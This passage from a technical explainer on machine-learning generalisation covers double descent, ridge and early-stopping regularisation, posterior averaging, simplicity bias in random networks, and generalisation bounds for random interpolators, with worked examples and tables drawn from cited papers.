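For a singular value sᵣ with left singular vector uᵣ, least squares gives the coefficient (uᵣ·y)/sᵣ, and ridge regression gives sᵣ(uᵣ·y)/(sᵣ² + λ). The two nearly agree when sᵣ² is much larger than λ. When sᵣ² is much smaller than λ, least squares magnifies the noise along uᵣ, while ridge regression shrinks the coefficient towards zero. Ridge regression multiplies the noise by sᵣ/(sᵣ² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ), however small the singular value.

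In the earlier case with two examples, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), a label error of 0.1 moved the second coefficient from 1 to 2. Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 gives 0.70 instead. When the second example was (1, 0.01), the exact fit gave 11, and ridge regression with the same λ gives 0.06. This is still wrong, because the data hardly determine the coefficient and the penalty pulls it close to zero. But the prediction is off by about 1 instead of 10.

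Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out the best λ for independent Gaussian features with variance 1. It is pσ²/‖β*‖², the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient, and it doesn't depend on the number of examples. The expected test error is then

σ² + σ² E[Σ 1/(sᵣ² + λ)]

where the sum covers all p directions, with sᵣ = 0 for those in which the training inputs don't vary. Adding an example adds a row to X, which cannot lower any singular value, so no term in the sum can grow. More data therefore never raises the expected error. The theorem holds for every true coefficient vector and every finite size, and also for any fixed penalty larger than the best one.

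They proved a similar result for model size. If the learner sees a random projection of the inputs onto p dimensions and tunes λ for each p, increasing p never increases the expected error. The weak-features example with 100 training examples is almost the same problem. Its average squared coefficient is 1/1000 and its omitted variance is 1 − p/1000, so the best λ is 1000 − p. The ridge column below comes from the formula above, with a standard large-problem approximation for the singular values, and is not a published result.

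| Features seen (p) | Least squares or minimum-norm fit | Ridge regression with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.92 | 0.995 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0.992 |
| 110 | 10.8 | 0.990 |
| 200 | 1.71 | 0.982 |
| 400 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The ridge fit has no peak. At 100 features its training error is about 0.82, so it is far from fitting the labels. It also does barely better than always predicting zero, because 100 examples provide little information about so many weak features. With all 1,000 features there is no residual, the best λ is zero, and ridge regression becomes the minimum-norm fit.

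### Tuned penalties outside the theorem

More data can increase the expected test error even when the ridge penalty λ is tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two features. In 98% of cases only the first feature is active and the label is 1. In the other 2% only the second is active and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The best-tuned ridge fit has an expected error below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. The same λ has to suit both the noiseless feature and the very noisy one, and a training set of two examples can contain both. The increase is tiny, and they conjecture that it cannot happen with Gaussian features and constant noise, even when the features are correlated. In a simulation with 30 features of two different variances, the test error of the unpenalised fit had two peaks as data were added, while that of the tuned fit had none.

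"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" also reports tests on neural networks, using the five-layer convolutional networks from the 2019 experiments on deep double descent. The dataset was CIFAR-100, chosen because these networks show a peak on it without added label noise. Each network trained for a million SGD steps with weight decay, the neural-network version of the ridge penalty. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked as width increased. With the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily. The best value changed with width, so a practitioner who picks one setting and then scales up the model may still see a peak.

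### Stopping early

Stopping gradient descent before it converges limits the fit in much the same way. Starting from zero with step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error along vᵣ by 1 − ηsᵣ². After k steps the coefficient is therefore

[1 − (1 − ηsᵣ²)ᵏ] (uᵣ·y)/sᵣ

Gradient descent learns directions with large singular values within a few steps. When sᵣ is small, the bracket is about kηsᵣ², so the coefficient is about kηsᵣ(uᵣ·y). The ridge coefficient is then about sᵣ(uᵣ·y)/λ. Stopping after k steps therefore acts roughly like a penalty of λ = 1/(kη), so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) studies the same procedure in the limit of infinitely small steps.

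With 100 examples and 110 features, the smallest singular value is about 0.5, so an exact fit doubles any noise in that direction. A ridge penalty of 1 multiplies the noise by 0.40 instead. Stopping gradient descent after k steps of size η, with kη = 1, multiplies it by 0.44 and takes about 420 steps at the largest safe step size. In a direction with a singular value of 10, all three methods give nearly the same coefficient.

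The stopping time needs tuning, just as λ does, because a fixed number of steps can produce the separate peak that Kuzborskij and colleagues found. In the 2019 experiments, even the best stopping time did not remove the peak over width for the ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-100.

### A random draw that allows for noise

A posterior that allows for noise limits the fit without any optimiser. Suppose that the true function really comes from the prior, and that the labels really carry the noise the model assumes. Given the training data, the true function f* and a posterior draw f then have the same distribution and are independent. Let m be the posterior mean, the average of all possible draws. At a new input,

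E[(f − f*)²] = E[(f − m)²] + E[(f* − m)²] = 2E[(f* − m)²]

The cross term is zero because f and f* vary independently around the same mean, and the two remaining terms are equal because f and f* have the same distribution. The last expectation is the posterior mean's *excess error*, its error beyond the noise in the test label. The excess error of one posterior draw is therefore exactly twice that of the posterior mean. This argument doesn't depend on linearity, so it also applies to a neural network whose prior and noise level are correct.

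The error therefore has no peak as the amount of data grows. The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any rule. A rule given one more example could always ignore it, so neither the lowest achievable error nor twice that error can rise with more data.

Nakkiran and colleagues call this kind of monotonicity trivial and warn that it concerns the average over all problems the prior could generate, so the error could still rise with more data on one fixed problem. Their theorem rules that out in the linear Gaussian model. With a prior variance of t, the posterior mean is the ridge fit with λ = σ²/t, which is the best λ when t equals the average squared coefficient. A draw from the posterior adds σ²Σ 1/(sᵣ² + λ) to the error. This is the same sum as before, and more data cannot increase it.

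In the next table, the learner sees all 1,000 features and the label noise has variance 0.01. The values exclude noise in the test label, and the posterior columns use the same approximation as before. The least-squares column is exact, so its value at 990 examples is slightly above the 1.0 from Nakkiran's approximate formula.

| Training examples | Least squares or minimum-norm fit | Posterior mean | One posterior draw |
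|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 990 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Random selection shows no double descent when it allows for enough noise. That tolerance for noise removes the peak, and the randomness only doubles the excess error. A random interpolator with the same prior still has a peak, like any other exact fit. Its error is about 0.29 at 900 examples and 1.1 at 990. A posterior computed with too small a noise variance also has a peak. With a variance of 0.0001, a hundred times too small, the error of one draw rises from 0.29 at 900 examples to 0.51 at 1,000, then falls to 0.10 at 1,100.

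The result concerns the amount of data, and model size has a different effect. In the weak-features example with 100 training examples, the error of one draw from the correct posterior is about 1.04 with 50 features, 1.09 with 110, 1.32 with 400 and 1.80 with all 1,000. The error rises throughout, with no peak and no second descent. A larger model leaves out less of the signal, but it also gives the draw more coefficients to vary, which raises the error of a single draw by more than the extra signal lowers it. The posterior mean, which is the ridge fit in the first table, improves at every step.

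Even the posterior mean can lose this steady improvement if the priors used at different model sizes don't describe the same problem. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes a Bayes risk that falls again as complexity grows, and attributes the second fall to the prior the modeller assigns to the parameters at each size.

### Averaging many networks

In linear regression, averaging random interpolators cannot remove the peak, because their average is the minimum-norm fit, which has the peak too. Averaging may help more with neural networks, because networks that start from different random weights learn different features.

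*Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) averages random-feature models trained on the same data, each with its own random first layer, and shows that the peak at the threshold shrinks as more models are averaged. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the averaged network has no second descent. In its account, a network of finite width is a noisy version of an infinitely wide one. The noise adds an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters, so quadrupling the parameters roughly halves it. On this view, a larger network improves beyond the threshold mainly because it depends less on its random start, and averaging reduces that dependence directly. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) concludes from a similar analysis that, for a fixed amount of computing, averaging several networks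 somewhat above the threshold appears better than training one very large network.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that with a reasonable prior, an average over the posterior should improve steadily with model size. They trained ResNet-18s of varying width on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 20% of the labels shuffled. They compared three predictors:

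- a single network trained by SGD;
- SWAG, which fits a Gaussian distribution around one trained solution and averages networks drawn from it;
- MultiSWAG, which does this around several independently trained solutions and averages them all.

The SGD networks showed double descent, most clearly with shuffled labels. SWAG reduced the peak, but it was still obvious with 20% of the labels shuffled. MultiSWAG improved steadily with width in both settings, and adding more independent solutions lowered its error further. The number of separate training runs therefore seems to matter more than careful sampling around one of them. Wilson and Izmailov count all of this as approximate Bayesian averaging, but they doubt that any current method draws close to independent samples from a network's true posterior. Their experiment provides good evidence about averages but little about a single random draw.

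Cheng and Spiegel used *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, a sampler that should come closer to the posterior. It adds random noise to each gradient step so that, in a long enough run, the parameters visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran eight chains with a Gaussian prior on five-layer image networks for CIFAR-10, kept ten draws from each chain, and averaged the predicted probabilities.

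Their most informative test used completely random labels in both training and testing. Nothing can be learned from such labels, so the best strategy is to give each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth. This strategy scores 2.303 on *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded label. At the width where they compared the two methods, SGD networks averaged 8.659 because they had become confident about noise, while the posterior average scored 2.303. A predictor that ignored the data would have done as well as the posterior average, so the test shows only that averaging avoided harm.

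The comparison is between an average of 80 noise-tolerant networks and single networks that fit their labels, so either the averaging or the tolerance could explain the missing peak. Another experiment by Cheng and Spiegel helps to separate the two. It averaged ordinary SGD networks, which fit their labels, and found that averaging works but takes many networks. With 20% label noise, it took about 32 networks before test error stopped rising between two widths near the peak. With fully random labels, 16 networks were not enough.

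It is doubtful that a standard posterior over a network's weights has the "correct" prior and noise level. Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian networks often predict better from a *cold* posterior, which gives the training labels more weight than Bayes' rule does. For squared error, this amounts to assuming less noise, and in the linear example assuming too little noise brought the peak back. Wilson and Izmailov reply that every model is misspecified, so it would be surprising if the standard weighting were best. This is a fair defence of cold posteriors, but it also implies that the factor of two and the removal of the peak are not guaranteed for real networks.

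### Does the curve depend on what one counts?

The horizontal axis of a double descent plot usually shows the number of parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that this axis often combines two ways of enlarging a model, and that the second descent begins where the experimenter switches from one to the other.

The clearest case is the decision-tree experiment in which Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to one tree, then added more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated it on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied each number separately. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, the error either followed the usual U-shaped curve or only fell. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered the error. They could move or remove the peak by changing the point at which they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. They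 found the same pattern when they separated the two steps of the boosting experiment.

Curth and colleagues find that two numbers can be varied in linear regression, the number of raw features and the number of fitted coefficients. When there are more raw features than the n training examples, the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to building n new features from the inputs alone and then running ordinary least squares on them. Adding more raw features improves those n features but leaves the number of fitted coefficients unchanged. When Curth and colleagues fixed the number of fitted coefficients below n and kept adding raw features, test error still fell, although the model never fitted its training data exactly. They could also produce several peaks in test error by alternating between adding raw features and adding fitted coefficients.

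One proposal replaces the parameter count with an *effective number of parameters*. For methods that predict with a weighted sum of the n training labels, this is n times the sum of squared weights, averaged over the inputs. Averaging the k nearest examples, for instance, gives n/k. On the training inputs, any exact fit gives n, because each prediction is that example's own label. On new inputs the number can be lower, and it is easy to calculate in the weak-features example.

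| Features seen (p) | Effective parameters on new inputs | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 102 | 1.92 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 10.8 |
| 200 | 101 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.90 |

By this measure, the model with 1,000 features is about as complex as the one with 10, and the second descent overlaps in complexity with the rise before it. Curth and colleagues found the same overlap in their experiments on trees, boosting and random Fourier features.

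Statisticians rarely saw a second descent because they often measured error on the original training inputs with freshly sampled labels. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old label at each input, so its error is twice the noise variance, whatever the model's size.

As an explanation, though, the folding is partly circular, because the sum of squared weights also determines how much label noise reaches a prediction. Beyond the threshold, the effective number of parameters times the noise variance, divided by n, is exactly the fitted-noise term that caused the peak. A plot of error against this number therefore has the main source of error on both axes. The work is most convincing as a criticism of using parameter counts to measure complexity, and someone who widens a model will still see the error rise and fall.

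Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks and describe extending their analysis to them as an open question. The extension would not be simple, because widening every layer together involves no visible switch like the one from adding leaves to adding trees, and because the prediction of a network that learns its features is not usually a weighted sum of the training labels. The linear analysis does apply directly to networks with a frozen random first layer.

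### A preference instead of a limit

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson recommends *soft inductive biases* as an alternative to restricting the hypothesis class. These let a model represent almost anything but favour some solutions over others. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ above 1. This model uses high powers only when fitting the data requires them. Across 100 repetitions on three problems of varying complexity, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every training-set size.

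The form of the preference matters more than whether there is one. In a well-known textbook example, Bayesian model comparison favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, and argues that a prior favouring low powers could have supported a polynomial of any degree.

A standard bound supports the general idea. If each function h in a countable class has a prior weight P(h), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h has a test error of at most

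(training error) + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/2n]

when errors lie between 0 and 1. The size of the class doesn't appear. Only the weight of the chosen function counts, so adding more functions does no harm if the good ones keep their weight. The bound holds for any method of choosing h, including gradient descent, but it limits the error from above and does not by itself predict a peak.

Wilson explains double descent using *effective dimensionality*, a count of the directions in parameter space that the data determine. It is Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives and α is a constant. As ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 got wider, this count rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test loss. He suggests that flat regions, where the parameters can change without raising the loss much, fill more of the space as a network grows,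 so they become easier to find in training.

Unlike the work of Curth and colleagues, this evidence comes from a deep network, but it is a correlation and does not establish what causes the second descent. Wilson acknowledges that rewriting the same network in different parameters can change its measured flatness. Curth and colleagues also object that the measure cannot explain the second descent in linear regression. There the matrix is XᵀX, whose non-zero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of X. Adding a feature cannot lower any of them, so the count cannot fall if α is fixed. Wilson reports a fall in his own linear demonstration, so that fall must depend on some further choice, such as how the features or α change with size.

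## Why random parameters do not give random functions

In the linear model, a random interpolator varies equally in every direction that the data do not constrain. In a neural network, however, drawing the parameters at random makes some functions much more likely than others. This effect is easiest to judge by comparison with a draw in which every function is equally likely.

A labelling picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data is right on half of the unseen inputs on average, whatever the true rule, as in the earlier example with ten yes-or-no features. It almost never does much better. With 64 unseen inputs, the chance that it gets at least 58 right is about one in 200 billion.

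### A perceptron with three parameters

A perceptron with two yes-or-no features a and b outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is positive and 0 otherwise, where x, y and z are its parameters. There are 16 possible functions of two such features, so picking one uniformly at random would give each a probability of 1/16. A commenter on the blog post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated the probabilities when x, y and z are instead drawn uniformly from a cube. The function that always outputs 1 has a probability of 13/48, while AND, which outputs 1 only when both features are 1, has a probability of 1/48. By symmetry, the function that always outputs 0 also has a probability of 13/48, so the two constant functions take up more than half of the cube.

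This changes what guess and check predicts. Suppose the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have the label 1. The only functions that fit are the constant 1 and NAND, which outputs 0 only when both features are 1. NAND has the same probability as AND, because reversing the signs of all three parameters turns one into the other. Guess and check therefore returns the constant with probability 13/14, or about 93%. It labels the unseen input (1, 1) correctly that often if the true rule is the constant, but only 7% of the time if the true rule is NAND.

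### Many settings for one function

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the parameters to the function the model computes with it. In an overparameterised network, many settings lead to the same function. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use computer programs to explain why more settings lead to a simple function than to a complex one.

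Suppose a computer reads programs from 100-bit strings and ignores everything after an end marker. If a program needs 20 bits, including the marker, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings encode it. A random string encodes this program with probability 2⁻²⁰, while a program that needs all 100 bits has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the strings were 1,000 bits long, the 20-bit program would still have probability 2⁻²⁰.

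A uniform draw over strings favours short programs, even though nobody specified that preference. The preference disappears if each program has only one valid string. It also has no effect on a rule that selects the single most probable string, because all strings are equally probable.

Networks can also have weights that can change without affecting the function. For example, if all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any values. When a function needs few units, many weights are free in this way.

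### Counting the functions of a small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this preference in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven yes-or-no features, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units each and one yes-or-no output. Seven features give 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and they checked that the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

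Some functions came up again and again in the 10 billion draws, which would almost certainly all have been different if every function were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has a probability of 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1%. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and about half of all random settings compute one of just 2⁶⁴ functions. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10 billion draws cannot measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰. The choice of prior, Gaussian or uniform with various spreads, made very little difference.

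Each function's complexity was measured by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repetition. All the common functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The tendency of random parameters to produce simple functions is called *simplicity bias*.

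The counts agree with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of how briefly one can describe an object:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an approximate description length for the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the theory predicts the form of a bias without proving that one exists. The evidence for the bias comes from the counts.

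They found the same pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Randomly sampled networks are unlikely to produce the same labelling of that many photographs twice, so the researchers estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, which matches a random network in the limit of infinite width.

Simplicity bias helps only when the true rule is simple. The small network's error on unseen inputs rose when it was trained on more complex rules, and it generalised badly when the rule was random. The network was trained with a variant of SGD, so the experiment is consistent with the simplicity-bias account but doesn't test guess and check directly.

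### What counts as simple

*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes the favoured functions as those with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes them. A commenter objected that the experiments used measures that detect only some kinds of regularity, and the post now links to this objection. The distinction matters for the post's own example of a simple function, which a short program can compute. It outputs 0 when an even number of pixels are black and 1 otherwise. With two pixels this function is XOR, which has no share of a perceptron's parameter space because no perceptron can compute it, so "simple" here has to mean simple for a particular architecture.

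Some model classes have no such bias. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, the bias requires a nonlinear parameter-function map. In linear regression, each setting of the coefficients gives a different function, and a Gaussian prior is the same in every direction.

Depth can create a preference for sparse functions even when the functions are linear. Buzaglo and colleagues sampled from linear models in which each coefficient is a product of several parameters, one per layer. The true function had only one non-zero coefficient. Two or three layers helped little, but many more layers produced sparser fits that generalised better, probably because a product of many random numbers is usually close to zero and occasionally large.

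Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise two later studies of simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues studied random networks without fitting them to data and found that most of the parameter space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

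Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by putting networks into a "chaotic" regime, in which each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. These networks generalised worse. Because this result shows what happens when the bias changes, it is better evidence than a correlation between probability and simplicity that the bias matters.

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias and is not a rival explanation. Whether a fit generalises depends on the test cases, so it cannot be determined from the parameter space and the training data alone. In the perceptron, for example, the constant function fills the same volume whether the true rule is the constant or NAND, but it generalises only when the true rule is the constant.

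### A guarantee for guess and check

Suppose the labels contain no noise, and a random draw from the prior computes the true rule exactly with probability P. The draws don't depend on the training data, so we can imagine making them all in advance and testing them in order. The true rule fits every training set, so guess and check stops at the first draw that computes it, unless an earlier draw fits the training data.

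After T = (1/P) ln(1/δ₁) draws, the chance that the true rule hasn't appeared is at most δ₁. Guess and check therefore almost always returns one of the first T functions drawn.

Now consider a bad function, with a test error above ε. The chance that it fits n independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any bad function among the first T fits is therefore at most Te^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ₂ and solving for ε gives

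ε = [ln(1/P) + ln ln(1/δ₁) + ln(1/δ₂)] / n

The test error is below this value with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. For fixed confidence, the bound scales as log(1/P)/n.

For the 20-bit program, P = 2⁻²⁰. With 1,000 training examples and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.005, for 99% confidence, the three terms are 13.9, 1.7 and 5.3, so the error is at most about 2.1%. Buzaglo and colleagues simplify the formula to [ln(1/P) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/n, where δ is the total chance of failure, which is looser and gives 3.0%. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of P, a rule about a thousand times less likely, with P = 2⁻³⁰, raises the error limit only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

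The same reasoning shows why choosing a function uniformly at random fails. With seven features, every rule has P = 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bound stays above 50% until there are about 190 examples, which is more than the 128 possible inputs.

Good fits can also far outnumber bad ones. A corollary by Buzaglo and colleagues implies that, with P = 2⁻²⁰ and 1,000 examples, at most about one in a million of the parameter settings that fit the training data (weighted by the prior) has an error above 10%. This holds for all but about one in a million training sets.

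For real images, nobody knows the true rule or its prior probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used the chance that a random draw fits all the training labels, which they write as P(U). It is at least as large as P, since any draw that computes the true rule also fits. A standard theorem then bounds the average error of the random interpolators:

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

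They estimated P(U) for sets of 10,000 images divided into two classes. The table gives their results for a four-layer convolutional network.

| Images | Test error after SGD | Bound for random interpolators |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The MNIST bound implies that P(U) is roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, so guess and check could never find such a fit in practice. But a network with random parameters is still far more likely to match all 10,000 labels than a uniformly random labelling, which would do so with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

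The bounds rank the datasets correctly, and they rose along with the measured error as labels were replaced at random. But the measured errors come from networks trained by SGD, while the theorem applies to random interpolators, so the comparison assumes the two behave alike. The bounds also depend on the scale of the prior. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the weight variances they had measured in trained networks, which were about a tenth as large, every bound exceeded 50%. The researchers suggest that SGD may have a stronger or better bias than random sampling.

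### A small network inside a large one

Applying the guarantee to a network requires a lower bound on P. Buzaglo and colleagues obtain one by assuming that a narrow network, the *teacher*, computes the true rule. The *student*, which has to learn the rule, has the same depth but wider layers. Each parameter takes one of Q values, including zero, all equally likely under the prior. The activation function must output zero when its input is zero.

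A student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and none of the remaining units affects them. If this requires m parameters to have particular values, then P is at least Q^(−m), and ln(1/P) is at most m ln Q. The other parameters can take any value, so they don't add to the data requirement.

The value of m depends on how easily a student can turn off its spare units. In a plain network, every weight from a spare unit to a copied unit has to be zero. If each unit has an adjustable scale that multiplies its input, setting a spare unit's scale and bias to zero is enough. Practical networks often include similar scales, for example in batch normalisation.

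The next table applies their formulas to a teacher with 100 input features, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output. In its plain form, this teacher has 1,131 parameters.

| Width of student's hidden layers | All parameters of the plain student | Parameters to fix, plain | Parameters to fix, with scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,461 | 1,241 | 1,192 |
| 100 | 20,301 | 2,121 | 1,512 |
| 1,000 | 1,103,001 | 12,021 | 5,112 |

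With scales, the data requirement depends mainly on the teacher until the student is many times wider than the teacher. If each parameter has four possible values, the bound guarantees an error below 10% with 99% confidence from about 21,000 examples at width 100 and 71,000 at width 1,000. In a plain network, the requirement depends on the product of the student's and teacher's widths, so the student's width matters more, but the requirement still grows much more slowly than the number of parameters.

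The main uncertainty is whether a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that, for their bound to match a ResNet18's error of about 30% on ImageNet, the teacher would have to be as small as a network with an eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters. They could not check whether such a network exists, because standard training might fail to find it even if it does. They also note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so an exact teacher is an idealisation. They extend the result to imperfect teachers, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

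For continuous weights, they proved a similar theorem only for networks with one hidden layer. It requires the training points to lie some distance from the boundary of each of the teacher's hidden units. On Gaussian data that distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so this version did no better than the one with Q values.

None of this predicts whether widening a network helps or harms a random interpolator. The bound rises slowly with width, but it is only an upper limit, so the actual error could rise, fall or stay the same. The bound also counts only one way to embed the teacher. A wider student has more ways, so the true P could be much larger than the proof assumes. Alexander and colleagues prove that width harms guess and check in matrix factorisation, which is compatible with this because they study a different kind of model and prior.

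### Random interpolators with noisy labels

The guarantee depends on the true rule fitting the training data. When some labels are wrong, the true rule doesn't fit them, and a random interpolator has to reproduce the errors.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel et al., 2024) addresses this case. In Chen and El Alaoui's summary, the features are binary, a teacher network with N* units supplies the correct labels, and noise flips some of them. They report that a random interpolating student with N units comes close to the best possible error once n exceeds roughly the larger of N*⁴ and N, regardless of how many weights the student has. "Close" may be too strong, because "tempered" usually describes an error that stays somewhat above the best possible without approaching chance.

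A rough calculation shows why the damage can be limited. If 10% of the labels are flipped, specifying which ones takes about 0.47 bits per example. If a random network can store the flips that efficiently, P(U) falls by a factor of 2^0.47 with each example, and for large n the bound based on P(U) gives an error of at most about 28%. On equally noisy test labels, the best possible error is 10% and guessing gives 50%. This sketch assumes how compactly a network can store the flips, which the published proof has to establish.

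Ignoring constants, the N*⁴ condition requires 10,000 examples for a teacher with 10 units and about 6 million for one with 50. Chen and El Alaoui note that N*⁴ is roughly the square of the number of weights in the teacher, so the theorem covers only cases with plenty of data.

### Typical linear classifiers

Random fits can generalise well even when each function doesn't have many parameter settings. In a linear classifier, every direction of the weight vector gives a different boundary, so it lacks the redundancy found in networks. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, drew directions uniformly from those that classify every training image correctly. They used a sampler designed for this problem because guess and check would have taken far too long.

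Theisen and colleagues trained on 350 images with 784 pixels each. For telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, nearly all the interpolating classifiers were at least 95% accurate on new images. For telling shirts from trousers, about 60% of them reached 95%, and nearly all reached 92%. They also added specially constructed training points to find classifiers that fitted all the original images but misclassified almost every new one. A guarantee that covers every interpolator has to allow for these, however rare they are.

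To explain the results, they analysed a simplified case in which all examples, both training and test, are equally similar to one another. After the examples in one class are multiplied by −1 and all examples are scaled to length 1, every pair has the same inner product ρ. The typical error is then about (1 − ρ)/(nρ), which is 2.6% for ρ = 0.1 and n = 350 examples. The error is low here because the data are regular, whereas the network theorems rely on simplicity bias.

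Chen and El Alaoui show how much depends on this assumption. If each class is a Gaussian cloud, the assumption can hold only when the distance between the centres grows with the number of dimensions. They kept this distance fixed and measured performance by the cosine of the angle between the fitted direction and the true one. When the ratio of examples to dimensions is small, the cosine for a typical interpolator is at most proportional to that ratio, so the fitted direction is nearly perpendicular to the true one. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, gradient descent did clearly better than a typical interpolator at every ratio they tested, from 0.01 up to about 1. The gap closes as the ratio grows, because fewer directions fit the data and nearly all of them lie close to the true one.

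## Experiments that compare randomly drawn networks with trained ones

Several groups have run experiments comparing random interpolators with networks trained by gradient descent, because upper limits on the error of random interpolators do not show whether gradient descent would do better on the same data. Their results disagree, partly because the groups trained their networks differently and used different criteria for accepting a random network.

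### How often each function appears

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training and random sampling reach the same functions equally often. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, and stopped at the first epoch with no training errors. They treated the network's list of labels for 100 test images as its function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They repeated the training a million times from new random weights and counted how often each function came up.

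Guess and check is impossible in practice with 10,000 images, so they used the same infinite-width Gaussian process approximation as Valle Pérez and colleagues. With squared error, one can sample directly from its posterior. Each sample gives a number for every test image, and the number's sign gives the label.

The two distributions were very similar. The samples shared 913 lists, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of lists made up 90% of each distribution, and their frequencies in the two distributions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random draws. Only about one list in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer, so both methods strongly favoured the same tiny fraction of the available fits.

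Mingard and colleagues suggest a reason for the agreement. The probability that random sampling finds a function is proportional to the function's volume, meaning its share of parameter space, while the probability that training finds it is proportional to the share of starting points that lead to it. If functions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, training probably also reaches a function with an enormous volume from a great many starting points. This argument is heuristic, and they don't claim to have proved it.

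Similar patterns appeared for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. Changing the architecture affected training and random sampling in the same direction. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, reduced the test error of networks trained with Adam on the clothing pictures from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability of the best function found, under both training and sampling.

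They conclude that the architecture is the main reason large networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. The choice of optimiser settings can still matter in practice. On the digits, with cross-entropy loss, raising Adam's batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the step size then reduced it to 2.14%.

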